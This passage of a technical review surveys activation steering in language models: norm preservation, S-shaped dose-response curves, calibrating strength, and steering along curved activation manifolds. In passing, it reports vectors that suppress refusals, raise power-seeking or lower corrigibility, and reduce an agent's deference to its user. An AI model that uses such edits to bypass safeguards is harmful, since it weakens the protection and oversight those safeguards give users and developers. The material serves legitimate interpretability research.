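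The fixed-angle results fit this account. The fixed-angle operation also turns long activations by the full amount, and at high scores it produced much higher perplexity than renormalised addition, although both preserve the norm. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that preserving the norm cannot by itself explain stability, and that how the edit is distributed over tokens also matters. They did not test whether the first token was responsible.

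### The direction of the remainder

None of the six operations changes the direction of the remainder. To test whether this matters, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and concept score fixed and turned the remainder by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) towards another direction. Perplexity rose by 22–23% on average and MMLU accuracy fell by more than a point. The damage was greatest when they turned the remainder towards directions in which activations vary a lot, which raised perplexity by 32–43%. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) similarly reports that scrambling the direction of a large component of the residual stream disrupted a model far more than shrinking that component.

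This result does not rule out COAST's approach of deliberately changing the remainder to spare other features, because Aparin and Gaintseva tried only a few directions in a small number of cases. A search over thousands of dimensions could still find a less harmful remainder than the one that plain rotation leaves.

### How far the findings extend

Direct tests of direction and length have produced different results in different architectures. Vardhan and Sai Teja either rotated activations in random directions or rescaled them, and made both changes move the activation by the same distance so that neither would do more harm just by being a bigger edit. In Pythia-410M, whose activations are typically 15 to 25 units long, a rotation of distance 1 raised the average negative log-probability per token by 0.368, while rescaling raised it by 0.009. But rescaling did more harm on a test of subject–verb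 agreement, where at a distance of 5 it lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and rotation lowered it by 1.6.

In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, small changes in length damaged next-token prediction about five times as much as rotations did. All the models that Aparin and Gaintseva steered also use RMSNorm. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Vardhan and Sai Teja edited several consecutive layers and rotated activations in random directions instead of towards a concept. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that every steering method can safely ignore length.

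Increasing the norm does not always help, either. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a norm-preserving rotation defended against harmful prompts better than a matched additive update. The two edits also displaced the activations in different patterns, so the advantage may not come from preserving the norm.

The choice of layer may matter more than any of these differences. Aparin and Gaintseva steered only at 75% depth, so only the last quarter of the layers acted on the edited activations. An edit in the middle of the network, where added vectors tend to work best, would pass through many more layers, and the best norm factor there could be quite different. They also used only difference-in-means directions, one random seed and two splits of the data. Their counts of which β gave the lowest perplexity total 70, but seven models, four datasets and two splits make 56 cases. They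 give no rule for choosing β for a new model, layer or task.

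## How behaviour responds to the strength setting

Nearly every edit described so far has a number that sets its strength. Choosing that number is easier when behaviour responds to it in a regular way. Control is smooth if a small change in strength never causes a sudden jump in behaviour, such as from Monday straight to Thursday. It is monotonic if increasing the strength never reduces the behaviour, and linear if equal steps in strength have equal effects. Control can be smooth without being monotonic, as when a behaviour gradually appears and then gradually fades as strength increases.

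### Why a steady push gives an S-shaped response

Even if steering has a linear effect inside the model, its effect on probabilities is not linear. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the one that shows the behaviour has probability p and log-odds log(p / (1 − p)) = α − 4, where α is the steering strength.

| Strength α | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
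| Probability of the behaviour | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Each step adds 2 to the log-odds, but the probability rises by 10 percentage points, then 38, 38 and 10. It rises smoothly throughout, but roughly linearly only in the middle. The effect also depends on the starting point. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability from 2% to 12% in one model and from 50% to 88% in another, so a vector can look weak in some tests and strong in others.

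When a model always picks its most probable answer, its output doesn't show this curve, because the answer flips at α = 4. The average over many questions can look gradual even though each answer changes abruptly, because the answers flip at different strengths.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain why log-odds might rise in a straight line. If a linear classifier can read a concept from an activation, and its weights point along the concept vector d, then adding m times d changes the concept's log-odds by an amount proportional to m, whatever the input. Examples in the prompt also raise the log-odds, with diminishing returns. For a strength m and N examples, their formula is

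log-odds = a·m + b + γN^k

where a, b, γ and k are fitted to the model's behaviour and k is less than 1.

The formula was tested on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, and up to 128 examples in the prompt. Its predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average probabilities. The response was nearly linear between strengths of −1 and 1 and flattened outside that range.

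Because the effects of steering and prompting add up, a long prompt can bring a model close to the steep part of the curve. A small increase in steering strength then changes its behaviour greatly, even though the curve is smooth. The formula predicted how many examples it took to make a persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

The pattern held at strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two, but broke down at larger strengths. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula describes averages over many questions, so it does not rule out the wide variation between inputs that Tan and colleagues found.

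### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive an S-shaped response from a simplified model of next-token prediction, and also work out how much harm steering does. They divide the vocabulary into separate groups, one for each concept. Every context contains tokens from a single concept, and the next token's probabilities depend only on that concept. A token is more likely after contexts of its own concept than after others. The model stores one vector for each context and converts it into token scores with a single matrix, without attention or normalisation. They also assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

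Steering with a difference in means then has a simple effect. Let M(z) be token z's average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. If p(z) is the token's probability without steering, its steered probability is proportional to

p(z) · e^(αM(z))

A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average M of the tokens that the steered model would produce. That average rises with α, so it overtakes one token after another. Suppose that only three tokens are possible and that two of them express joy:

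| α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "table" (M = 0) | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | under 1% | almost 100% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at 32% when α is about 2.25 and then declines, although the total probability of joy tokens keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. Most tokens' probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall, and tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those in it. Only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more probable. The target concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve.

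The log-odds need not change linearly with α, although they do in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. In the example, they rise by 1.2 per unit of α at first and by 1.8 per unit between α = 3 and α = 5.

Steering is useful at strengths where the concept already appears often but the output has not yet narrowed to a few words. The best strength varies from prompt to prompt because the peaks occur at different strengths in different contexts.

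To measure the cost, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the model's training loss, the average negative log-probability it gives to the correct next token. For small α, the loss rises by approximately

½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M among the tokens that the unsteered model would produce, averaged over contexts. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the damage but only about doubles the gain in the target concept, so the first units of strength are the cheapest.

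Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily harms overall performance depends on assuming perfect training. A real model makes errors, and a vector that happens to correct one could lower the loss slightly.

As the steering strength α grows in a real transformer, the added vector becomes much larger than the prompt's contribution to the activation. The final normalisation step then removes the vector's length and keeps only its direction. The output probabilities therefore approach those the model would compute from the steering vector alone, which are the same for every prompt. The loss levels off as the prompt's influence disappears.

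### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. At each strength, they generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. They also measured the loss on a million tokens of web text.

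The results matched the predictions about tokens and loss well. As strength increased, the probabilities of most of the leading tokens rose and then fell. The loss was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at extreme strengths. At a strength of 200, the most probable tokens under the joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

The S-shaped concept curve was less dependable, and the paper's appendix describes this prediction as "more often true than false". Early layers gave the most exceptions, and the curves were messier for harder concepts such as lying than for joy. At some strengths, the most probable token was a punctuation mark, so the text degenerated and the concept disappeared.

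When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the concept score rose, dipped and rose again as the steering strength increased. This exception came from the measurement, because the judge had counted text with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of the early rise.

Under its standard instructions, the judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a high score at high strength does not mean the text is usable.

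### Curves that rise and then fall

Steering too strongly lowers the score when judges look for a convincing display of the behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capitals to imitating Marie Curie, by adding a vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each response for the trait, coherence and relevance.

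As strength increased, trait scores rose to a peak at low to moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples peaked at higher strengths, so the right strength depends on the number of examples as well as on the behaviour.

Bas and Novak's results are less consistent about which behaviours respond best to steering. Personas and writing styles rank above personality traits in their analysis of strength, but in their comparison with prompting, personality traits average 90.8 and personas 67.1. Public figures rank last in both.

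Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found more than one kind of curve relating behaviour to steering strength within a single model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model activates about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Yap ran it as an agent on 50 tasks, where it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Five vectors targeted traits such as autonomy and persistence.

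- Autonomy and deference followed a smooth inverted U. At a strength of 2, the autonomy vector reduced questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Above 5, the model made no tool calls at all.
- The vector for eagerness to use tools first had the opposite of its intended effect. At a strength of 2, the share of tasks without any tool calls rose from 38% to 58%. At 3, that share fell to 26%, and the average number of calls reached 4.26, up from 1.34 without steering. Most of them were web searches.
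- Persistence and risk-taking showed only suppression. More strength made the model ask fewer questions, but it did not take other actions instead.

Someone who tested the tool-use vector only up to a strength of 2 would have concluded that it did not work. But the evidence for a sudden transition comes from very few strengths, and a finer sweep might show a more gradual change. Yap also found that how accurate the probes behind the vectors were did not predict the type of curve. The probes for risk-taking and tool use explained almost the same share of the variation in their traits (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), yet only the tool-use vector redirected the model's behaviour.

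### Potency and maximum effect

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, the dose needed for half of its full effect, from the size of that full effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) applies this distinction to steering. It measures the effects of the same vectors in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the prompt includes tool descriptions and the model works over several turns. For each setting, it fits an S-shaped curve with four parameters: a starting level, a final level, a midpoint and a steepness.

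The final levels in chat and agent use differed by at most 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the midpoints, the strengths that produced half the effect, often differed a lot. As an agent, Gemma 3 12B reached its midpoint at 62% of the strength needed in chat. For a vector that suppressed refusals in Qwen2.5 7B, the midpoint fell from 17.0 in chat to 6.2 in agent use, while in Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 4.8 to 5.9. A strength tuned in chat can therefore be too high for one agent and too low for another.

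A refusal rate can't fall below zero, so two vectors can reach the same final level even if one is much more effective. The similar final levels are therefore not evidence that the vectors were equally effective in both settings.

Pinto mainly criticises summarising such a comparison with one ratio, the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. This ratio can vary with the strength α even when the two curves have the same shape. Suppose the curve from the log-odds example has log-odds of α − 4 in chat and α − 6 in the agent setting. The curves differ only by a shift of 2, but the ratio is 0.24 at α = 4 and 0.91 at α = 8.

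In Pinto's data, whether an agent seemed more or less sensitive than a chatbot depended on the dose. The ratio between their sensitivities was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others in all five tests that he could score. As the dose increased, the ratio rose from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama and fell from 10.05 to 0.84 in one of the Qwen tests.

Midpoints can also mislead if the curve is not S-shaped. In one test with OLMo 2 7B, the agent's response was almost complete at a dose of 30 but had vanished by 43, as the text became incoherent. The fitted curve placed the midpoint at 37, where the response was already falling, which implied that the agent needed 20 more units than the chatbot. But the agent's response first reached one half at a dose about 4 units lower than the chatbot's. Pinto excluded this test from his conclusions.

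Only Llama shifts clearly upward, and the confidence interval for that shift includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high doses. The argument against a single ratio does not depend on this result, because when Pinto left Llama out, the ratio still fell on both sides of 1 in all four remaining tests.

### The steerability slope

The standard one-number summary of a strength curve comes from Tan and colleagues. As in their test of individual inputs, they fit a straight line to the logit differences at seven strengths, but here they first average the differences over the dataset. The slope of this line is the vector's steerability. Because the seven multipliers λ, evenly spaced from −1.5 to 1.5, are symmetric around zero and their squares sum to 7, the slope is

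S = (λ₁m₁ + … + λ₇m₇) / 7

where m₁ to m₇ are the average logit differences. Braun ranks datasets by this score, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses it as its measure of success.

The logit difference equals the log-odds of one answer against the other, so it turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. In the two-answer example, the slope is 1 at every point, whatever the model's initial preference. The slope is therefore a good measure of how strongly a vector shifts the model's preference within the tested range.

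The slope of the log-odds against steering strength doesn't show how much strength a model needs before its behaviour changes. If α is the strength, two models with log-odds of α − 4 and α − 6 both have a slope of 1, but the second needs two more units of strength to reach 50%. A straight line also hides any bend in the curve. For most of the personas that Bas and Novak tested, a line fitted over the whole range of strengths tested slopes downwards, even though moderate steering strengthened the trait. The slope also depends on the length of the vector. The multiplier scales the vector, so a vector twice as long gives twice the slope over the same range of edits.

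### Units for the setting

Raw strength values do not carry over between models. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, reduced sycophancy with unit vectors for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge". The best strength was 2,000 in Gemma 2 27B and 200 in Qwen 3 32B, whose activation vectors are shorter at the steered layer.

Papers often express steering strength as a fraction of the activation's norm. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does this to compare models of different sizes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's norm, replacing h with h + α‖h‖s, and tries values of α from 0 to 1.

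Vectors with the same strength relative to the activation norm can still have different effects. Across six tests, Pinto's chat midpoints differed by a factor of up to 479 in raw units and 21.7 after he divided them by the activation norm. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also scales its edits by the norm, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 of a small model to 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore added vectors 2.5 times as long at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. Layer 24 is also close to the output, which may have contributed to the incoherence.

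Steering strength can also be measured in units of the length of the difference in means, which can be much smaller than the activation norm. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model, reports difference vectors 33 to 59 units long and activations 244 to 391 units long. Adding a vector as long as the activation would therefore have moved the activation about seven times as far as the difference in means.

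| Setting | Range | What an equal setting keeps equal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw α with a unit vector | unlimited | length of the added vector |
| α relative to the norm | unlimited | added length as a share of the activation's length |
| Multiple of the difference in means | unlimited | distance relative to the gap between the examples |
| Angle in a fixed plane | 0° to 360° | position within the plane |
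| Target concept score | −1 to 1 | cosine with the concept direction |
| Transport fraction λ | 0 to 1 | share of the way to a fitted destination |

The shape of the response also depends on whether strength is measured by α or by the angle through which the activation turns. If an activation is at right angles to s, adding a vector along s of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the activation's norm turns it by 27°, 45°, 56° or 63°. Each equal increase in α adds less to the angle than the one before, so a behaviour that changes linearly with α cannot also change linearly with the angle.

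*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* converts between some of these units. It sets rotation to an angle θ and sets the target to cos θ for methods that take a concept score. The match is only nominal for Angular Steering, because its angle applies to the part of the activation inside its rotation plane.

A bounded setting is convenient but does not ensure a useful effect. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) swept Angular Steering from −90° to 150° and reports an average gain of only 2.2 percentage points. It attributes this to the fixed target angle, which removes differences between inputs. However, the test rotated activations at a single layer, while Vu and Nguyen's original Angular Steering method acts throughout the model.

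*iLens* (2026) lets the user set the strength of an edit as an output probability q instead of in internal units. It converts q into log-odds and uses the model's gradients to find approximately the smallest edit that would produce them. To replace one concept with another, it aims for a probability of 0.01 for the old concept and then 0.99 for the new one (log-odds of −4.6 and 4.6). The gradients describe the model accurately only near the original activation, so a large edit may miss its target.

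### Calibration

No unit of measurement makes a strength setting transferable, so researchers have to calibrate it for each model, vector and use. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the highest strength that can be used before the output narrows to a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. Within that limit, they choose the strength that most increases the concept's presence in the output while keeping the rise in loss below a set threshold. A user who needs only a certain amount of the behaviour can instead choose the lowest strength that produces it.

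The upper limit on strength matters because a broken model can look like a successfully steered one. Without steering, Qwen gave the sycophantic answer to 84% of Kelkar and colleagues' two-choice questions. If steering made it answer at random, that rate would fall to about 50%, which would look like a large improvement. Kelkar and colleagues therefore compared each vector with ten random ones at the same strength. In Qwen, the random vectors also reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the measured effect may not depend on the chosen direction.

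*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) sets the steering strength automatically. It uses the largest strength at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, a measure of how much they differ, stays within a set limit. This needs no labelled examples, but the divergence rises with wanted and unwanted changes alike, so a tight limit can also block the intended behaviour.

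In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) calibrated the steering layer and strength for seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, he used multiple-choice questions to find the layer where steering had the largest combined effect in both directions. He then tried strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer and measured accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. He set a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on the loss of accuracy. A strength was acceptable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within that limit on every benchmark. Raj kept the acceptable strength with the largest effect, or zero if none helped, and tested it on new questions without further tuning.

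| Budget for lost accuracy | Settings with a strength other than zero (of 56) | Behaviour and accuracy both confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The average gain in probability was nearly the same on the tuning questions (0.125) as on the new ones (0.124). Most settings that failed on the new questions missed the accuracy requirement. Some failures are likely because choosing the strongest setting that passes favours settings that passed partly by luck.

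Benchmarks of this size also make it hard to confirm that accuracy stays within the 1-point budget. If steering changed the results on 5% of 1,500 questions but corrected as many answers as it spoiled, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy would still extend about 1.1 points below zero. A model can therefore fail this test without having lost a full point of accuracy.

Settings within the budget still reduced performance outside the three benchmarks. With the 3-point settings, on average, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points. With only 64 problems, however, the decline in mathematics was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 settings.

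Calibration on multiple-choice questions did not guarantee that the behaviour in written answers would consistently increase or decrease with the strength setting either. Raj steered three behaviours in both directions on 24 open-ended prompts each, and a language model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | Unsteered | Steered to increase it |
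|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended when steered in either direction. Steering against hallucination made the answers slightly less accurate on average, as did steering towards it. In Llama 3.1 8B, some steered answers never ended, and Raj left those prompts out of the ratings.

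## Following the curved shape of natural activations

Increasing the strength of an intervention moves the activation along a path, and intermediate strengths are useful only if the model can process the activations along that path correctly. Additive steering moves in a straight line, but the model's natural activations may lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface called the activation manifold. If they do, a straight line between two of them can leave the surface and pass through states that the model never produces on its own. Manifold steering moves along the surface instead.

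### Why a straight line can miss the natural states

Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or about 154°. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre and between 0.81 and 1.22 from each of the seven days, so it does not clearly represent any of them. The midpoint of the arc from Monday to Thursday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, and every point on the circle is within 0.45 of a day. For neighbouring days, the straight line stays close to the circle, so it hardly matters whether steering follows the line or the arc.

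Keeping the activation's length constant, as rotation does, would not generally solve the problem, because the circle of days is not necessarily centred on the origin.

A concept can also be easy to read with a linear probe but hard to steer with a fixed vector. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, gives the example of a helix whose points are (t, cos t, sin t). The first coordinate equals t, so a linear probe can read t exactly. Raising t from 0 to π should move the activation from (0, 1, 0) to (π, −1, 0), but adding π to the first coordinate gives (π, 1, 0), which is not on the helix. A fixed vector fails here because the direction needed to change t depends on its current value.

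### Weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether following the curve gives better intermediate behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. There were 49 questions, seven for each answer.

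To fit the activation manifold, the researchers reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA and averaged them for each correct answer. The seven averages, or centroids, one for each day of the week, formed a loop with the days in order. The researchers then joined the centroids in a closed loop with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. Each point on the curve has a coordinate u, which for days of the week is its angle around the loop, and the spline function s converts u into an activation.

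For a start h₀ and an end h₁ with coordinates u₀ and u₁, the two kinds of path are:

straight line: (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

manifold: s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

If the days are evenly spaced along the manifold, moving along it a third of the way from Monday to Thursday gives Tuesday's activation. Moving a third of the way along a straight line gives a mixture of two-thirds Monday and one-third Thursday. Both paths end at Thursday, so the choice of path matters only for the settings in between.

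Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour. For each answer, they averaged the model's probabilities for each of the seven days and for all other tokens combined. They took the square root of each probability, which places every set of probabilities on a sphere, and fitted a spline on that sphere. This curve, the behaviour manifold, is also a loop, because the model gives most of its probability to one day and most of the rest to that day's neighbours.

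They repeated the procedure for months, letters and ages. Letters and ages have a first and a last value, so their curves stay open.

If the two manifolds have the same shape, points far apart along one should correspond to points far apart along the other. Wurgaft and colleagues measured this by correlating distances along the behaviour manifold with distances between activations, taken either along the activation manifold or in a straight line.

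They then steered between pairs of values in 50 steps, averaging the results over 16 prompts. At each step, they measured how far the model's output was from the nearest point on the behaviour manifold, using the Bhattacharyya distance between two sets of probabilities p and q:

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

The distance is 0 if p and q are identical. If p gives Monday all the probability and q splits it evenly between Monday and Thursday, the distance is −log √0.5, or about 0.35. The naturalness energy is the sum of these distances along the path, and it is low when the steered outputs resemble the model's ordinary ones.

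| Task | Correlation, along the manifold | Correlation, straight line | Energy, along the manifold | Energy, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Energy was 2.8 times lower on average along the manifold than along the straight line. Along the manifold, probability moved steadily from one value to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between values that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens were more probable than any single day, month, letter or age.

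Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would make the model's behaviour follow it. The search started from a straight line and did not use the activation manifold, yet the activations it found curved towards that manifold. For weekdays, a path along the manifold accounted for 77% of their variation, compared with 42% for a straight line. The match was weakest for ages (47% against 24%).

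### A grid of words and a car in a valley

The next task used a two-dimensional layout that the model could learn only from the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the cells of a 5-by-5 grid. Each prompt listed 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring cells. With enough of this text, the model predicts words from cells next to the current one, and its activations form a similar grid.

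A smooth surface through the 25 centroids gave two coordinates. Changing one moved the model's predictions almost entirely vertically on the grid, and changing the other moved them almost entirely horizontally. Straight-line steering again made the predictions jump. Distances along the two manifolds had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances between activations.

The last test used a small video model trained on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must build up momentum to escape a valley. The model turns each frame into 64 numbers and predicts the next frame. Its activations for different positions lie on a curve that folds back on itself, so the wall at one end and the goal at the other have similar activations. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Steering along a straight line blurred the car, which then jumped to its destination.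 *The world inside neural networks*, an account of the experiment by the interpretability company Goodfire, adds that some straight lines cross the activation for a different position, making the car suddenly appear there.

The correlation between the two manifolds was 0.99 in this model, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. This contrast partly reflects how Wurgaft and colleagues measured the model's "behaviour". They computed probabilities for each position from the activation's distance to points on the activation manifold, not from the predicted images. Some agreement between the two curves is therefore built in, and the predicted images are better evidence.

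### Learning the curve without labels

The language experiments also compare the two methods unevenly. Manifold steering replaced only the activation's 64 PCA components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. This could explain part of the difference in energy. Neither edit is ordinary additive steering, which shifts each prompt's activation instead of overwriting it.

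Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, compared the straight line and the spline fairly by confining both to the same 64 dimensions. They used the same four tasks, but mainly aimed to find a curve without labelling each prompt with its answer or deciding in advance whether the concept forms a loop or a line.

The method trains an encoder, a small network that converts an activation into a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the distance between the model's corresponding outputs. To steer, an optimiser searches for the path between two activations that is shortest when measured by these codes. The researcher still has to list the possible answers, such as the seven days of the week.

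Energies in the table can be compared only within a row. The last two columns show the probability of the intended answer at the end of the path, which was the same for the straight line and the spline.

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, spline | Energy, learned path | Final probability, straight line or spline | Final probability, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
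| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

The spline's advantage over the straight line nearly disappeared, but neither edit steered well. On the weekday task, a day was the most probable next token at no more than 5% of the points along either path, and only 29% of paths ended with the intended day as the most probable token. Paths that barely change the model's output cannot show which shape is better, so the near-tie doesn't overturn the earlier result, though it does show that the result depends on how the edit is applied.

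The learned path reached its target more often and was more natural for weekdays and months, but it was less natural for letters and ages. For ages, it passed through only 14% of the ages between the start and the target, compared with 95% for the spline, so it reached the target without going through the ages in order.

This comparison is uneven too, because the learned path replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation. When Oozeer and colleagues confined their encoders to the 64 dimensions, none of the 22 versions they tried steered better than the straight line. Testing a straight line that replaced the whole activation would show how much the curve contributes, but they left that for later work. The curve may contribute little, because the optimiser starts from a straight line and may not move far from it.

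### Curveball Steering

The methods described so far need a set of possible answers, which behaviours such as rudeness do not have. Curveball Steering (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) needs only examples with and without the behaviour.

The method uses kernel PCA, which in effect gives each activation extra coordinates made from products of up to two or three of its entries, then applies PCA. A straight line in this new space can correspond to a curve in the original one. As a rough illustration, suppose the new coordinate is the square of a single number. Adding 3 to the square moves the number from 1 to 2, but from 2 only to 2.65, so equal steps in the new space are unequal in the original one.

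Let φ be the map into the new space and ẑ the unit vector between the two groups' averages there. The edit is:

h ← φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αẑ) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))]

The first term moves the activation in the new space and maps it back. The inverse φ⁻¹ is approximate and loses whatever the new space does not represent, so the second term restores it. At α = 0, the activation does not change. If the kernel uses no products, the method reduces to steering along a straight line in the space found by ordinary PCA.

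Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball Steering on artificial data, with two groups of points on a sphere in 512 dimensions. It performed similarly to adding a fixed vector when the sphere was large and therefore nearly flat. As curvature increased, the fixed vector pushed points far off the surface, and at the highest curvatures Curveball Steering pushed them about a third as far. Some of the growing gap arose because the researchers increased the curvature by shrinking the sphere but kept the same range of strengths, so the same added vector was a larger step relative to the sphere's size.

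They then steered two small chat models. The first four rows of the table give the percentage-point increase in the probability of the matching answer to a two-choice question. The last four give the increase in a judge's score out of 100 for written answers. Corrigibility is willingness to accept correction.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, fixed vector | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, fixed vector |
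|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball Steering won seven of the eight comparisons on two-choice questions. On written answers, it won three, tied one and lost four, including a very large loss on rudeness in Llama. These figures measure only the intended behaviour, so the gains could have come with more side effects.

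The evidence linking these results to curvature is weaker than in the artificial data. Raval and colleagues compared curved with straight distances for four of the behaviours, using autoencoders, networks that compress activations into codes and decode them back into activations. Many of the ratios of curved to straight distance were well above 1, which they take as evidence against a flat space. But they measured the curved distance in activation units and the straight distance between codes, so a decoder that doubled every distance would give a ratio of 2 even if the space were flat.

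The paper also suggests a check that researchers can make before choosing a method. For the three behaviours in the table where Curveball Steering clearly beat the fixed vector in Llama, it tended to move an activation further when its paired example was further away (correlations of 0.38 to 0.54). The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility, where the fixed vector did better, and between 0 and 0.14 for the four traits in written answers. The method may therefore help by adapting the size of the edit to the input, whether or not it follows a natural curve.

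### When a straight line is enough

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) propose a more direct test, dividing the distance along the manifold by the straight-line distance. In the circle of weekdays, this ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days, 1.15 for days two steps apart and 1.38 for three. Xu and colleagues suggest using a curved path when the ratio is above 1.2.

They applied the test to about 2,000 personas, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict, in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each persona's vector was the model's average activation over 40 questions with that persona minus its average without one. They linked each vector to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route through these links from one persona to another, and smoothed it with a spline. To steer, they added the vector for a chosen point on this route to the model's activation, so each edit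 is ordinary additive steering and only the choice of vector follows the curve.

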